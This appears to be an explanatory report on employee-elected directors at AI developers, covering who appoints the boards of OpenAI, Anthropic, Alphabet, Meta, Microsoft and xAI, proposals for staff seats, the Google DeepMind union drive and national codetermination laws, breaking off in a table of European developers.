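# Employee and worker directors on the boards of AI developers: appointment, duties and conflicts

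## What a worker director is and who appoints the boards of AI companies

A worker director is a board member whom a company's employees, or a union that represents them, elect or nominate, and who has the same vote as any other director. Worker directors are common in much of Europe, where the law in many countries gives employees of larger companies a right to some of the seats. This is a form of codetermination, the legal right of workers to take part in governing a company through board seats, other elected bodies or both. Worker directors are rare in the United States, where most frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) have their headquarters.

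### What a board does and who elects it

The directors hire the chief executive, set that person's pay and can dismiss them. They approve the budget, large deals and new share issues, and they decide whether to put a sale of the company to its shareholders. They must also monitor the risks that managers take. They do not manage the business day to day, and they act by majority vote, often after a committee has reviewed the matter. No single director can give an employee an order. A worker director on a board of ten has one vote, access to the board's papers and a chance to persuade the other nine directors.

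An AI developer's board can deal with matters concerning individual models. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has a Safety and Security Committee, which, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, oversees safety and security practices across the organisation. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's original restructuring plan, concluded from the final terms that the nonprofit can halt a model's release.

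American and British companies normally have one board, made up of executives and outsiders. Large German companies have two. A management board of executives runs the business, and a supervisory board appoints and oversees those executives but does not manage the business. Nobody may sit on both. Worker directors in a two-board company normally sit on the supervisory board, so the chief executive is not a fellow member. In a one-board company, the worker director sits on the same board as the chief executive, who is also their boss in their regular job.

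Shareholders normally elect the directors, in the United States usually once a year and with votes in proportion to their shares. The sitting board limits shareholders' choice, since it generally proposes only as many candidates as there are seats and often fills vacancies between elections itself. A founder who holds shares with extra votes may be able to decide the result alone. Nonprofits have no shareholders, and at many of them the directors choose their own successors.

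Directors owe two main duties, whoever appointed them. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in the company's interest, not for personal gain or for an outside party. The duty of care requires them to be informed and to take reasonable care in making decisions and overseeing the company. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, lists three things its directors must consider: the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

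A director owes the same duties regardless of who appoints them. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time in 2024 that even the directors whom an independent trust elects to Anthropic's board owe duties to the company's stockholders. A worker director is likewise a full director and does not have to vote as the staff wish.

### Four roles that people confuse with it

An inside director is an executive or other employee who sits on the board but whom the staff did not choose. Three of the six members of OpenAI's board in November 2023 were inside directors: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, came from outside the company. Employees therefore held half the seats, the same share that German law reserves for workers' representatives on the supervisory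 boards of the largest companies, but the staff had chosen none of them.

But no employee had voted for any of the three, because OpenAI's nonprofit board picked its own members. Sutskever had no mandate from the researchers who worked under him when he sided with the outside directors to dismiss Altman. Most of the staff then turned against the decision, but they had no vote to reverse it, so they threatened to leave. Altman was chief executive again five days after his dismissal, following what Time described as a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who held valuable equity.

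An inside director below the chief executive usually has the seat because of a management job, and a chief executive who can take away that job has considerable influence over how the director votes. Worker directors are also employees and may worry about promotion, but their colleagues elect them and can decline to re-elect them.

A former employee who joins a company's board is not necessarily a worker director either. Paul Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. He left in 2021 and returned as a director in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, though the OpenAI Foundation named only its own board in the title of its announcement. He probably understands the researchers' work better than most directors could,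 but the staff had no vote on his appointment.

Employee shareholders are probably the most likely source of confusion at AI companies, which pay their staff heavily in stock. Employee shareholders vote as owners, if their shares carry votes. Their voting power depends on how many shares they hold, so an early engineer may have as many votes as hundreds of recent hires combined, and people who resign can often keep their votes. An election for a worker director, by contrast, typically gives each current employee one vote.

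Employees and investors can own a large part of a company without having any say over its board. According to OpenAI, when it completed its restructuring in October 2025, 47% of the for-profit company belonged to current and former employees and to investors other than Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. None of that stock carries a right to appoint a director, because the Foundation appoints them all.

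Anthropic has gone further than its rivals in giving employees a vote of their own. Its registration statement provides for Class E shares, which go to employees other than the co-founders, carry no economic rights and vote only on "certain limited matters". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that these votes depend almost entirely on how many shares an employee has pledged to charity, so an employee who has pledged nothing has little or no vote. On his reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board. That may well be more power than a single board seat would bring, but Class E shares do not entitle their holders to see the board's papers or hear its discussions.

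A works council is a body elected by employees and separate from the board. Managers have to inform and consult it on workplace matters such as working hours, monitoring software or redundancies, and it has a veto on some of these. Its members represent the workforce. They do not owe the company a director's duties, and they do not vote on the appointment of the chief executive or on the company's strategy.

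A union negotiator bargains with the company to get good pay and conditions for the union's members. A worker director who treated a board meeting as a round of bargaining could breach the duty of loyalty. The roles overlap in practice. German supervisory boards, for example, often include the head of the works council or a union official. That person has different obligations in each role, and sometimes has to deal with the same redundancies in both roles on the same day.

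### Who appoints the directors of six AI developers

The table is current as of December 2026. For Google DeepMind and xAI, it lists the parent company's board, because that board has control.

| Developer | Who appoints the directors | Who can remove them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them | The Foundation, at any time, though not exclusively |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; stockholders elect the others, and the co-founders control 50.1% of that vote | Generally the trust, for the directors it elects; stockholders, for the others |
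| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Alphabet's shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most of the votes | Alphabet's shareholders |
| Meta | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Shareholders |
| Microsoft | Shareholders, with one vote per share | Shareholders |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Elon Musk, who controls the vote for every seat | Musk, by the same votes |

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints the directors of the OpenAI company. Mostly the same people sit on both boards, so they are largely appointing themselves. Under the structure that OpenAI announced in October 2025, all the Foundation's directors at the time also joined the company's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board as an observer without a vote. A second director was due to leave the company's board within a year. When the bankers David Vélez and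 Robin Vince became directors in July 2026, the Foundation announced them for both boards at once.

OpenAI states that the Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time. *Not For Private Gain* adds that only the Foundation can appoint directors, but others can also dismiss them. A director nominated by staff would therefore need the Foundation's approval to join the board, and might be dismissed even with the Foundation's support.

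Anthropic's stockholders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust both elect directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic created the trust to balance the public's interests with those of stockholders. Shortly before the company listed on the stock market, the pseudonymous writer loops worked out who had elected each director in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026). Holders of common stock had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three of the trust's four board seats, and the fourth was vacant. If the vacancy led to a tied vote, Dario Amodei could break the tie.

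Razavi's seat is the closest on that list to a worker director's, because she was a nominee director, one whom a particular group puts forward. In her case, the group was a class of investors. Employees with voting common stock could help choose the two Amodeis as shareholders, but employees as a group had no seat to fill.

The listing in November 2026 left the trust with its four seats and changed the vote for the other three. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that the seven co-founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote, so the public cannot outvote them. Anthropic warned prospective buyers in its filing, quoted in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), that ordinary stockholders would generally be unable to affect the election of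 directors.

The trustees choose their own successors. According to Lichtenberg, the trustees in October 2026 were Neil Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the defence analyst Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and a fifth seat was empty. None of them works for Anthropic, and the staff have no formal role in selecting them.

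xAI became part of SpaceX in 2026, and one man now decides who sits on the board above it. Before SpaceX listed its shares, Musk held 85.1% of the votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its own registration statement, describes two routes to the same result: he elects a majority of the board through a special class of shares, and the remainder through his majority of all the votes combined. In a letter of June 2026 CII (2026), the Council of Institutional Investors, objected that holders of the special class would keep their power to elect and remove 51% of the directors for as long as one such share existed. Musk's own seat is safer still. Only the special class can vote him off the board, Fortune (2026) reported, which in practice means that he would have to vote against himself.

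Alphabet and Meta also have shares with unequal votes, a structure that The Next Web (2026) called common among large American technology companies. Google DeepMind has no independent shareholders to elect a board, because Alphabet owns it. Microsoft is the only one of the six where no founder, parent or nonprofit can decide board elections alone. A staff candidate there would have to win over a broad range of investors, most of them institutions.

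As of December 2026, none of these boards has a known staff-elected member. Some employees, including Altman and the two Amodeis, sit on them as inside directors. At OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, the rules give the power to fill every seat to someone other than the workforce. At Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, shareholders vote on every director. No American law requires any of the six companies to add a worker director, so the first one would need the consent of whoever controls the seats now. At Meta that is Zuckerberg, and at OpenAI it is the Foundation's board, on which the chief executive has a vote.

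## What a staff seat is meant to achieve, and the proposals so far

People want a worker director at an AI developer for different reasons. Some hope to protect the staff's jobs and pay. Others want the board to hear from people who know how the company builds its models, or want a check on managers who take risks with safety. Some also make the democratic argument that people who live under a company's power should help govern it. Anyone designing a seat should settle its purpose first, because the purpose affects who should vote, how many seats there should be and what the director needs to see.

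### What each purpose requires

If the aim is to protect the staff's own interests, everyone on the payroll should have a vote, including the sales team and the cooks. The director then needs a say on pay, redundancies and the automation of the company's own jobs. But an employee has a personal stake in many of these matters and may have to leave the room when the board discusses them. A union can press for higher pay without this conflict because it owes the company no duty of loyalty. Where staff can bargain through a union, protecting their interests is probably the weakest reason for wanting a board seat.

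Shop-floor knowledge is what people learn by doing the work, such as which safety tests a team skipped to meet a launch date. A director can bring it to the board only if they still do the work or stopped recently. One seat may be enough, because a single well-informed director can change the others' minds. The board could even appoint an engineer without an election, although colleagues will probably tell more to someone they chose. This knowledge goes out of date fast in AI, so long terms are a bad idea unless the director keeps their regular job.

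Checking management is the most demanding aim. The director has to learn of a problem before the board decides, which means reading test results and incident reports as well as the managers' summary of them. The director also needs protection from dismissal, because they may be checking their own boss. One director cannot outvote nine others, so the board needs either several worker directors or outside directors who are willing to side with them. The check also depends on the staff wanting more caution than the managers do, which is not always the case.

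Staff seats meant to provide democratic legitimacy should be filled by secret ballot, with one vote per person, and there should be enough of them to change decisions. A single seat could do harm if managers used it to claim the staff's consent to decisions that the staff had no power to stop. Who should vote depends on why people deserve a vote. Employees are the right electorate if the reason is that the company rules their working lives, but only a tiny part of it if the reason is that AI will change people's lives.

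One seat cannot serve all of these purposes equally well. For example, a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities might check management very well but lose the election to a colleague who promises better stock terms.

### Proposals aimed at AI developers

The best-known demand for a staff seat at a company that now develops frontier AI came from a protest about sexual misconduct. On 1 November 2018, about 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of misconduct by executives. Fortune (2018) reported that their demands included an employee representative on the board of directors. They asked Google to appoint one person and did not mention an election. Money's *Google Employees Are Protesting the Company’s Handling of Sexual Misconduct Cases* reports that the organisers expected the representative to help "ensure accountability" and secure permanent resources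 for their other demands, so they seem to have mainly wanted a check on management.

A week after the walkout, Google accepted several of the protesters' other demands but would not add an employee representative to the board of Alphabet, its parent company (D'Onfro, 2018, *Read Google CEO's response to employee sexual harassment protests*). A year later, the Los Angeles Times' *The Google walkout* (2019) compared the demands with the company's answers and recorded no response to the demand for a board seat.

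Some employees then turned to the shareholders. In December 2018, they and several investment firms sent Alphabet a resolution that criticised the company for failing to add a worker representative, BenefitsPRO reported, but the resolution asked for a study of tying executives' bonuses to measures such as diversity. Its sponsors admitted that it could not pass without the support of the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. At the annual meeting in June 2019, shareholders rejected all 14 shareholder proposals (Abril, 2019, *Alphabet Executives Confronted By Frustrated Employees at Shareholder Meeting*).

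A later proposal for employee directors did go to a vote. Its text is in PRI's *Non-Management Employee Representative Director at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, an entry in an investor network's database of resolutions. The proposal asked only that Alphabet's nominating committee include some employees from below management in its initial list of candidates whenever it looked for new directors. The committee could reject all of them, and the staff would have no vote. An employee who reached the board this way would be an inside director, because the sitting directors would have made the choice.

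The proposal won 2.55% of the votes, most likely at the 2022 annual meeting, since the latest events it cites are from 2021. The founders, Page and Brin, controlled about 52% of the votes, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. That explains why the proposal failed, but not why it did so badly. If both opposed it, other investors cast at most 48% of the votes, and only about a twentieth of those were in favour. That share would be slightly higher if many of the other investors did not vote.

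Those investors showed almost no interest in an employee director, but they were willing to oppose the founders to get more power for themselves. Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) reports 3.94 billion votes for a proposal to give every share an equal vote, and 8.87 billion against. Support was about 31%, or nearly two thirds of the votes that the founders did not control. Alphabet's staff could do little as shareholders to support an employee director, because the company pays them partly in a class of stock that carries no votes.

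The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras proposes a far larger change in *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (2025). Workers at an AI company would elect a second chamber to sit beside the existing board, which would represent investors. The two chambers would jointly choose the top managers, and major strategic decisions would need a majority in each. This would give staff a veto, which even half the seats on a single board does not guarantee.

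She argues that AI changes quickly and that companies learn what their systems can do long before regulators, so outside rules tend to arrive late or miss their target. In her view, whistleblower protection does not solve this, because companies can offer departing employees generous pay in exchange for silence. The people who build the systems have the knowledge, and she believes they also have ethical concerns that the public would like to see in the design process. She concludes that they need binding power in each major company decision. Her step from knowledge to ethics is doubtful, because an engineer may understand a danger and still vote to launch, particularly if the launch will raise the value of their shares.

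*Shared Code*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, is more cautious. It recommends that frontier developers give workers a significant voice, and suggests worker-run committees with more say over decisions now left to managers. It describes German codetermination favorably but sets no number of seats. It also points to Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotech company that gave its employees shares with ten votes each when it went public in 2021. This may over time give employees control of the board, but because that control would come from ownership, staff with few shares would have little influence.

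No frontier developer is known to have adopted either plan.

### Proposals for all large companies

Politicians and experts have also proposed staff seats at large companies in general, which would include AI developers without naming them. Three of the proposals come from American senators. The fourth comes from the International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, which Spain's labour ministry set up. The committee published its report in February 2026, with Ferreras as first-named author. *Towards a Right to Shape AI*, also by the committee, summarises its proposals.

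| Proposal | Companies covered | Seats that employees would elect | Outcome by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward Work Act, Tammy Baldwin, 2018 | Companies listed on American stock exchanges | At least one third | Congress has not passed it |
| Accountable Capitalism Act, Elizabeth Warren, 2018 | American companies with revenue above $1 billion a year | At least 40% | Congress has not passed it |
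| Corporate Accountability and Democracy Plan, Bernie Sanders, 2019 | Listed companies, and others with at least $100 million in yearly revenue or assets | At least 45% | A presidential campaign plan, never enacted |
| Report to the Spanish government, 2026 | Companies with 50 or more employees | One third up to 1,000 employees, half above that | A recommendation |

Baldwin's bill would cover Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, as well as SpaceX and Anthropic, which listed in 2026. A developer could avoid it by staying private. Staying private would not exempt a developer from Warren's bill, because coverage depends on revenue.

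These proposals could fit awkwardly with Anthropic's board, which has seven seats. Baldwin's third and Warren's 40% would both round up to three worker directors. Unless the board grew, these directors would take either all three of the seats that stockholders now fill or some of the four that the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills to protect the public. Sanders's 45% would round up to four, a majority.

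The Spanish committee would let a company, if the workers' representatives agree, leave its board as it is and give the works council a vote with the same weight as the board's. If employees elect directors instead, those directors would have the same duties as the others and the same access to information and committees. The committee separately recommends that works councils have a veto over AI systems that employers bring into the workplace. That would help a call-centre worker whose employer buys a monitoring tool, but it would not give staff at the company that develops the tool a say in whether to build it.

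### The union drive at Google DeepMind

The London staff of Google DeepMind have tried to gain influence through a union, in a dispute mostly about military work. In February 2025 Google removed from its website a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), one DeepMind employee complained that managers had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures each.

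In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted on whether to seek recognition, which would oblige Google to bargain with the union. The union reported 98% support, but only its members voted, so the figure doesn't measure support among other staff. The union and Unite, another union, then asked Google to recognise them as representatives of at least 1,000 London employees.

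The workers wanted an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* also lists the return of the old pledge, an independent ethics oversight body, and a right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds. Neither that list nor the shorter one in the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) includes a board seat. One anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff could regain leverage with a seat at the table in ethics reviews or deployment decisions, "or even on the Alphabet board", but the campaign did not take up the idea.

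Google refused voluntary recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reported that this opened a period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could go to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent body that can force an employer to recognise a union. The same two unions had already taken a case about Google's British company to the committee. Its *CAC Outcome* (2025) dates from November 2025, and six months later Google still had no recognised union in Britain. The unions have also collected staff signatures to prove their support. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* says that only Acas or the committee will see the names.

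The campaign gained attention in October, when the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over Google's military work. She had helped organise a demonstration outside the office in February and, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, had come to believe that petitions were not enough and staff should have gone on strike. *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026) reported that another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, left because he considered Google's oversight too weak for classified military settings. In November a third union, Prospect, gained access to Google's British offices to recruit members, after a change in the law (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

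At the start of December, DeepMind staff were about to vote in a ballot covering 1,200 people, according to Steinhorn (2026) in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. The organisers hoped that more than half would take part. Even a clear win might not bring the changes they want, because the unions have formally asked to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reported that business strategy and corporate governance are understood to be out of scope. Google's lawyers now take a similar position, according to employees who spoke to Steinhorn.

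This limit is a good argument for a board seat. A board may discuss strategic matters such as military contracts and ethics policy, which a recognised union may have no right to negotiate. However, the seat would have to be on Alphabet's board, because Alphabet controls DeepMind. The London staff are a very small part of Alphabet's workforce and could not count on winning a company-wide election.

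American law also does not require companies to negotiate strategy or governance with a union. In November 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* urged staff to organise informally instead, arguing that companies cannot risk losing a dozen top researchers at once. Its suggested demands include outside evaluators with the same access as employees, more openness about how the company divides its computing power, and fair treatment of staff accused of leaks, but not a board seat.

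The essay also describes a scenario in which staff groups at OpenAI and Anthropic agree that both will refuse to build a type of model that is hard to monitor, so that neither company fears falling behind. It says such a deal might be close to illegal. A worker director could hardly take part in one, because directors owe loyalty to one company and cannot exchange promises with a competitor's staff.

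### Whether staff favour caution

The largest staff revolt at an AI company is evidence against a common assumption among supporters of a staff seat, that employees are more careful than their managers. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Three days later, employees published a letter threatening to join Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the directors resigned and brought back Altman and Greg Brockman. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal as a director. The signatories called for new independent directors but did not ask for one from the staff.

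Many of the signatories had a great deal of money at stake. OpenAI was preparing to let employees sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and a collapse of the company would probably have ended the sale. But they may have signed out of loyalty to Altman, or out of anger that the board had told them little about its decision beyond its view that he had not been consistently candid. The letter was not a vote on safety, but the directors whom the staff wanted to remove included those most associated with caution, and almost nobody at the company defended them in public.

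A worker director on that board would have been under heavy pressure to vote for Altman's return. They might also have warned the other directors before the dismissal how staff would react. The board would then have known the risk it was taking, though whether that would have led to a better decision depends on one's view of the dismissal.

The evidence from 2026 is more favourable to the assumption. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes several letters from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including a petition called "pacing the frontier" that more than 1,000 people backed. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to trace how Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after researchers criticised it. OpenAI's staff also claim some credit for the company's support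 of a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California, but the company told Curi that its positions follow from how quickly the technology is advancing. At Anthropic, several employees publicly endorsed the concerns of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned over the company's safety practices.

These campaigns show what the most active employees think. The companies employ many times more people than signed the petition, and Curi attributes the researchers' influence to a small group with extremely scarce skills. A salesperson at OpenAI has no such leverage but would have an equal vote in a staff election. But some people who agree with a petition will be afraid to sign it. OpenAI fired three employees on 1 October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, an accusation Astral Codex Ten believes is false.

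The campaigns also differ in what they oppose. DeepMind's organisers want Google to stop working with certain armed forces. One of them told Steinhorn that American colleagues worry more about AI wiping out humanity than about military contracts. In November more than 500 Google employees objected to a policy that would cut schools off from the company's search engine if they turned off its AI features, according to Engadget's *Employees call out Google over AI Search in schools*. A director elected on one of these issues might have no firm view on the others.

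The strength of this evidence also depends on what staff stood to lose. Signing a petition for a slower pace risks little, whereas the OpenAI staff of 2023 had reason to fear for their shares. The resignations of Coxon and Liguori are better evidence of conviction, because each gave up a well-paid job. But every cautious employee who resigns leaves one fewer cautious voter in staff elections. An anonymous survey of the whole workforce about particular trade-offs between safety and speed would be more informative than any of these episodes. Until someone runs one, it seems safest to assume that a worker director will favour caution when the staff have little to lose by it, and that their vote is uncertain when caution threatens the company's value.

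### Whether staff can speak for the public

Even cautious employees may represent everybody else poorly. The Collective Intelligence Project warns that staff cannot always be relied on to act in the public interest, particularly when a small elite stands to gain a lot of money. Curi reports that pay packages for the most sought-after researchers have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Cameron Chell, who runs a company that makes military drones, told Dennis that Google's protesters can afford their principles because of their salaries. That could also count in their favour, since people who can easily find another job are freer to object.

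The project's alternative is to bring in the public directly. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who study a question, hear from experts and make recommendations. *Shared Code* cites Belgium's permanent citizens' council as a sign that such bodies can be effective and popular. For AI companies, it suggests a council of rotating experts and members of the public to handle the most divisive questions. The council might hold a seat on the company's board. Separate juries of specialists could judge how serious a worrying test result is.

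Such a council would resemble the public much more than a research team in San Francisco does, but it would know much less. Its members would depend on the company for information about unreleased models, and would have only a few meetings to learn what an engineer has learned in years. Ferreras's complaint that regulators find out too late applies at least as strongly to the council. If the company picks the topics and pays for the meetings, it can also steer the council away from the decisions that matter most. *Shared Code* leaves open whether the council's conclusions would be binding.

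Defenders of worker directors also reply that shareholders and executives do not represent the public either. The Collective Intelligence Project accepts that employees have broader interests and values than those two groups. It wants any system of worker voice to include support staff and product testers as well as elite engineers. The Spanish committee would go further and make companies identify workers throughout their supply chains, with the aim of including them in the vote. In AI, these workers would include the people, many of them in poorer countries, who label data for low pay. The committee also wants worker directors to keep close ties to trade unions that cover whole industries, so that the directors do not think only of their own company.

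A wider electorate would make the vote fairer among workers, but none of these measures gives a vote to people who are affected by AI but do not work on it. The Spanish committee argues that workers should have seats because the company governs them, much as citizens vote because the state governs them. This argument does not require workers to resemble the public, but it supports giving staff a say over their working lives much more strongly than it supports letting them decide, on behalf of everyone else, how much risk from a new model is acceptable.

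The objection has little force if the seat is meant to inform the board, because a director who can report that a safety test was rushed is useful whether or not they are typical of the population. A company that also wanted public legitimacy could give one seat to a citizens' council and another to the staff. The staff director could then tell the council's director when the managers' account of a model was incomplete.

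## Where the law already requires worker directors

Few AI developers are subject to the European laws that require worker directors, or to the similar rule that China introduced in July 2024. Some are too small, others are incorporated in places without such a law, and a growing company can often lawfully avoid the rules.

### Four facts to look up

Whether an AI developer must have worker directors depends first on its country of incorporation, because that country's law governs the board wherever the researchers work. A Delaware corporation that directly employs 3,000 engineers in Munich does not need worker directors. If it employs them through a German subsidiary, German law gives the engineers seats on the subsidiary's board, but not on the Delaware parent's board, which decides which models to train.

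The legal form also matters, and the letters after a company's name usually show it. In Germany, an AG is a stock corporation and a GmbH is a private limited company. *Grundzüge der Unternehmensmitbestimmung in Deutschland* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that German law covers only the legal forms it lists. A company with a foreign legal form is therefore exempt even if its head office is in Berlin.

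Headcount is harder to establish. Annual reports usually give one worldwide figure for the group, while most of these legal thresholds are based mainly on staff in the country itself. The periods also differ. Sweden uses the average for the last financial year, France uses the headcount at two consecutive year-ends, and Germany uses the number of people the company usually employs.

A company's headcount also depends on which workers the law includes. German law counts people who work remotely or in the field, but not freelancers. Data labellers who work for an outside contractor are not the developer's employees. Staff of subsidiaries may count towards the parent's total. Germany's *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976) adds them whenever the parent controls the group and has a legal form that the act covers. The law for smaller companies normally adds them only if the parent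 has a formal control agreement with the subsidiary.

German practice generally leaves staff employed abroad out of the headcount that determines workers' share of board seats. A developer with 2,400 employees, of whom 900 work in Germany, would therefore normally have to give workers a third of the seats rather than half. In a 2017 case about the travel company TUI, the EU's Court of Justice accepted a related restriction, letting Germany exclude the staff of foreign subsidiaries from electing the parent's worker directors (Lafuente, *Revisiting worker representation on boards*, 2025).

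### The national rules

The table gives the general rule in each country and omits special regimes, such as Germany's for coal and steel.

| Country | Companies covered | Threshold | What the staff get | Current rule dates from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | AG, GmbH and some other forms | More than 500 employees | One third of the supervisory board | 2004 |
| Germany | AG, GmbH and some other forms | More than 2,000 employees | Half of the supervisory board, but the chair can break ties | 1976 |
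| France | Sociétés anonymes (SA) and partnerships limited by shares | 1,000 permanent employees in France, or 5,000 worldwide | One seat on a board of up to eight, two on a larger one | 2015 for the thresholds, 2019 for the seats |
| Sweden | Limited companies and some other forms, if they have a collective agreement | 25 employees | Two seats, or three in companies with at least 1,000 employees and several lines of business | 1987 |
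| Netherlands | Public and private limited companies (NV and BV) | 100 employees in the country, a works council and €16 million in capital and reserves | Works council recommends candidates for one third of the supervisory board | 2004 |
| China | Limited liability and joint-stock companies | 300 employees | At least one seat, with an exception | July 2024 |
| United Kingdom | Companies in the main share-listing category | None | No right to a seat; the company chooses among three methods | 2018, kept in the 2024 edition |

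Germany's law for smaller companies is the One-Third Participation Act (*Gesetz über die Drittelbeteiligung der Arbeitnehmer im Aufsichtsrat*, 2004). A GmbH does not normally need a supervisory board, but must create one when it has more than 500 employees. The Act also covers some stock corporations below that number if they were registered before 10 August 1994, but most AI developers were founded later.

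The 1976 act also fixes the size of the board at companies with more than 2,000 employees. The board has 12 members at companies with up to 10,000 employees, 16 at those with up to 20,000, and 20 at larger ones. On a board of 12, two of the six worker directors are union representatives and four are employees of the company, one of whom must come from its senior staff. At an AI developer, that person might be the head of a research division, whose interests may be closer to the managers' than to those of most colleagues.

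Worker directors who hold half the seats still have less power than the shareholders' representatives. If the board cannot elect a chair by a two-thirds majority, the shareholders' representatives choose one, so the chair almost always comes from their side. If a vote is tied, the board votes again, and if the second vote is also tied, the chair's vote counts twice. The news report *Co-Determination Under Pressure* (2026) notes that this favours the shareholders in deadlocks. The worker directors can win only if at least one shareholder representative votes with them or does not vote.

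Companies that directly and mainly pursue scientific, educational or charitable aims are exempt. A nonprofit AI institute might qualify, but a company that does research in order to sell its models would probably struggle to show that science is its main aim.

Parliament last amended both German acts in August 2021, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, and the thresholds still applied in May 2026. In 2022 the legal scholar Caspar Behme proposed raising them to 1,000 and 5,000 in exchange for counting employees abroad. Under his plan, a developer with 800 employees would no longer need worker directors, but one with 1,500 employees in Germany and 4,000 elsewhere would have to give them half the seats instead of a third.

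**France.** The requirement applies once a company has met one of the two headcounts at the end of two consecutive financial years. Its shareholders then choose whether the staff representatives on the board are elected by employees or appointed by a works council or the leading unions. The law does not cover the société par actions simplifiée (SAS), a form popular with start-ups that lets founders design the company's governance largely as they like.

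**Sweden.** The threshold of 25 employees would cover an AI start-up years before any other law in the table. However, a local union must have a collective agreement with the company, and the union decides whether to take up the seats and who fills them. Many young technology companies have no such agreement, so their employees would have to organise first.

In the Netherlands, a company must meet the conditions for three years before the rule applies. The works council can then recommend people for a third of the supervisory board. The board must normally nominate them for the shareholders to appoint, but it can object in court if it considers a candidate unsuitable. The candidates may not be employees of the company, so they are worker directors only because the works council recommends them. At an AI developer, the council could recommend an outside expert on AI safety but not a researcher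 who runs the company's own safety tests.

**China.** Under the Company Law in force since 1 July 2024, a company with at least 300 employees must have an employee representative on its board of directors. The staff choose the representative through an employee congress (a body of elected delegates) or another democratic procedure. Companies with a separate board of supervisors that includes employee representatives are exempt. Chinese supervisors monitor the directors but do not appoint the managers, so they have much less power than a German supervisory board.

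Companies listed in mainland China can no longer use this exception. The securities regulator told them to abolish their boards of supervisors by 1 January 2026 and give the boards' work to an audit committee of directors. A mainland-listed company with 300 employees must therefore have a worker director.

**The United Kingdom.** The UK Corporate Governance Code gives boards three ways to hear from staff: a director appointed from the workforce, a formal advisory panel, or a designated non-executive director. Boards can combine these methods, or choose another and explain why it works. Only the first puts a member of staff on the board. Most companies have preferred the designated non-executive, who need not have worked for the company or have a mandate from its employees.

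Some European countries have much weaker rules or none for private companies. Lafuente's book covers ten EU countries where worker directors are rare or have weak legal support, including Belgium, Italy, Ireland and Poland. Where a company incorporates in Europe can therefore determine whether its staff get any board seats.

### Which AI developers have to comply

The headcounts in this table are approximate and date from 2025, except for DeepMind's, which comes from the union campaign of 2026.

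| Company | Country and legal form | Employees | Must it have worker directors? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral | France, SAS | Several hundred | No |
| Aleph Alpha | Germany, GmbH | A few hundred | No |
| DeepL | Germany, SE | About 1,000 | Depends on how it became an SE |
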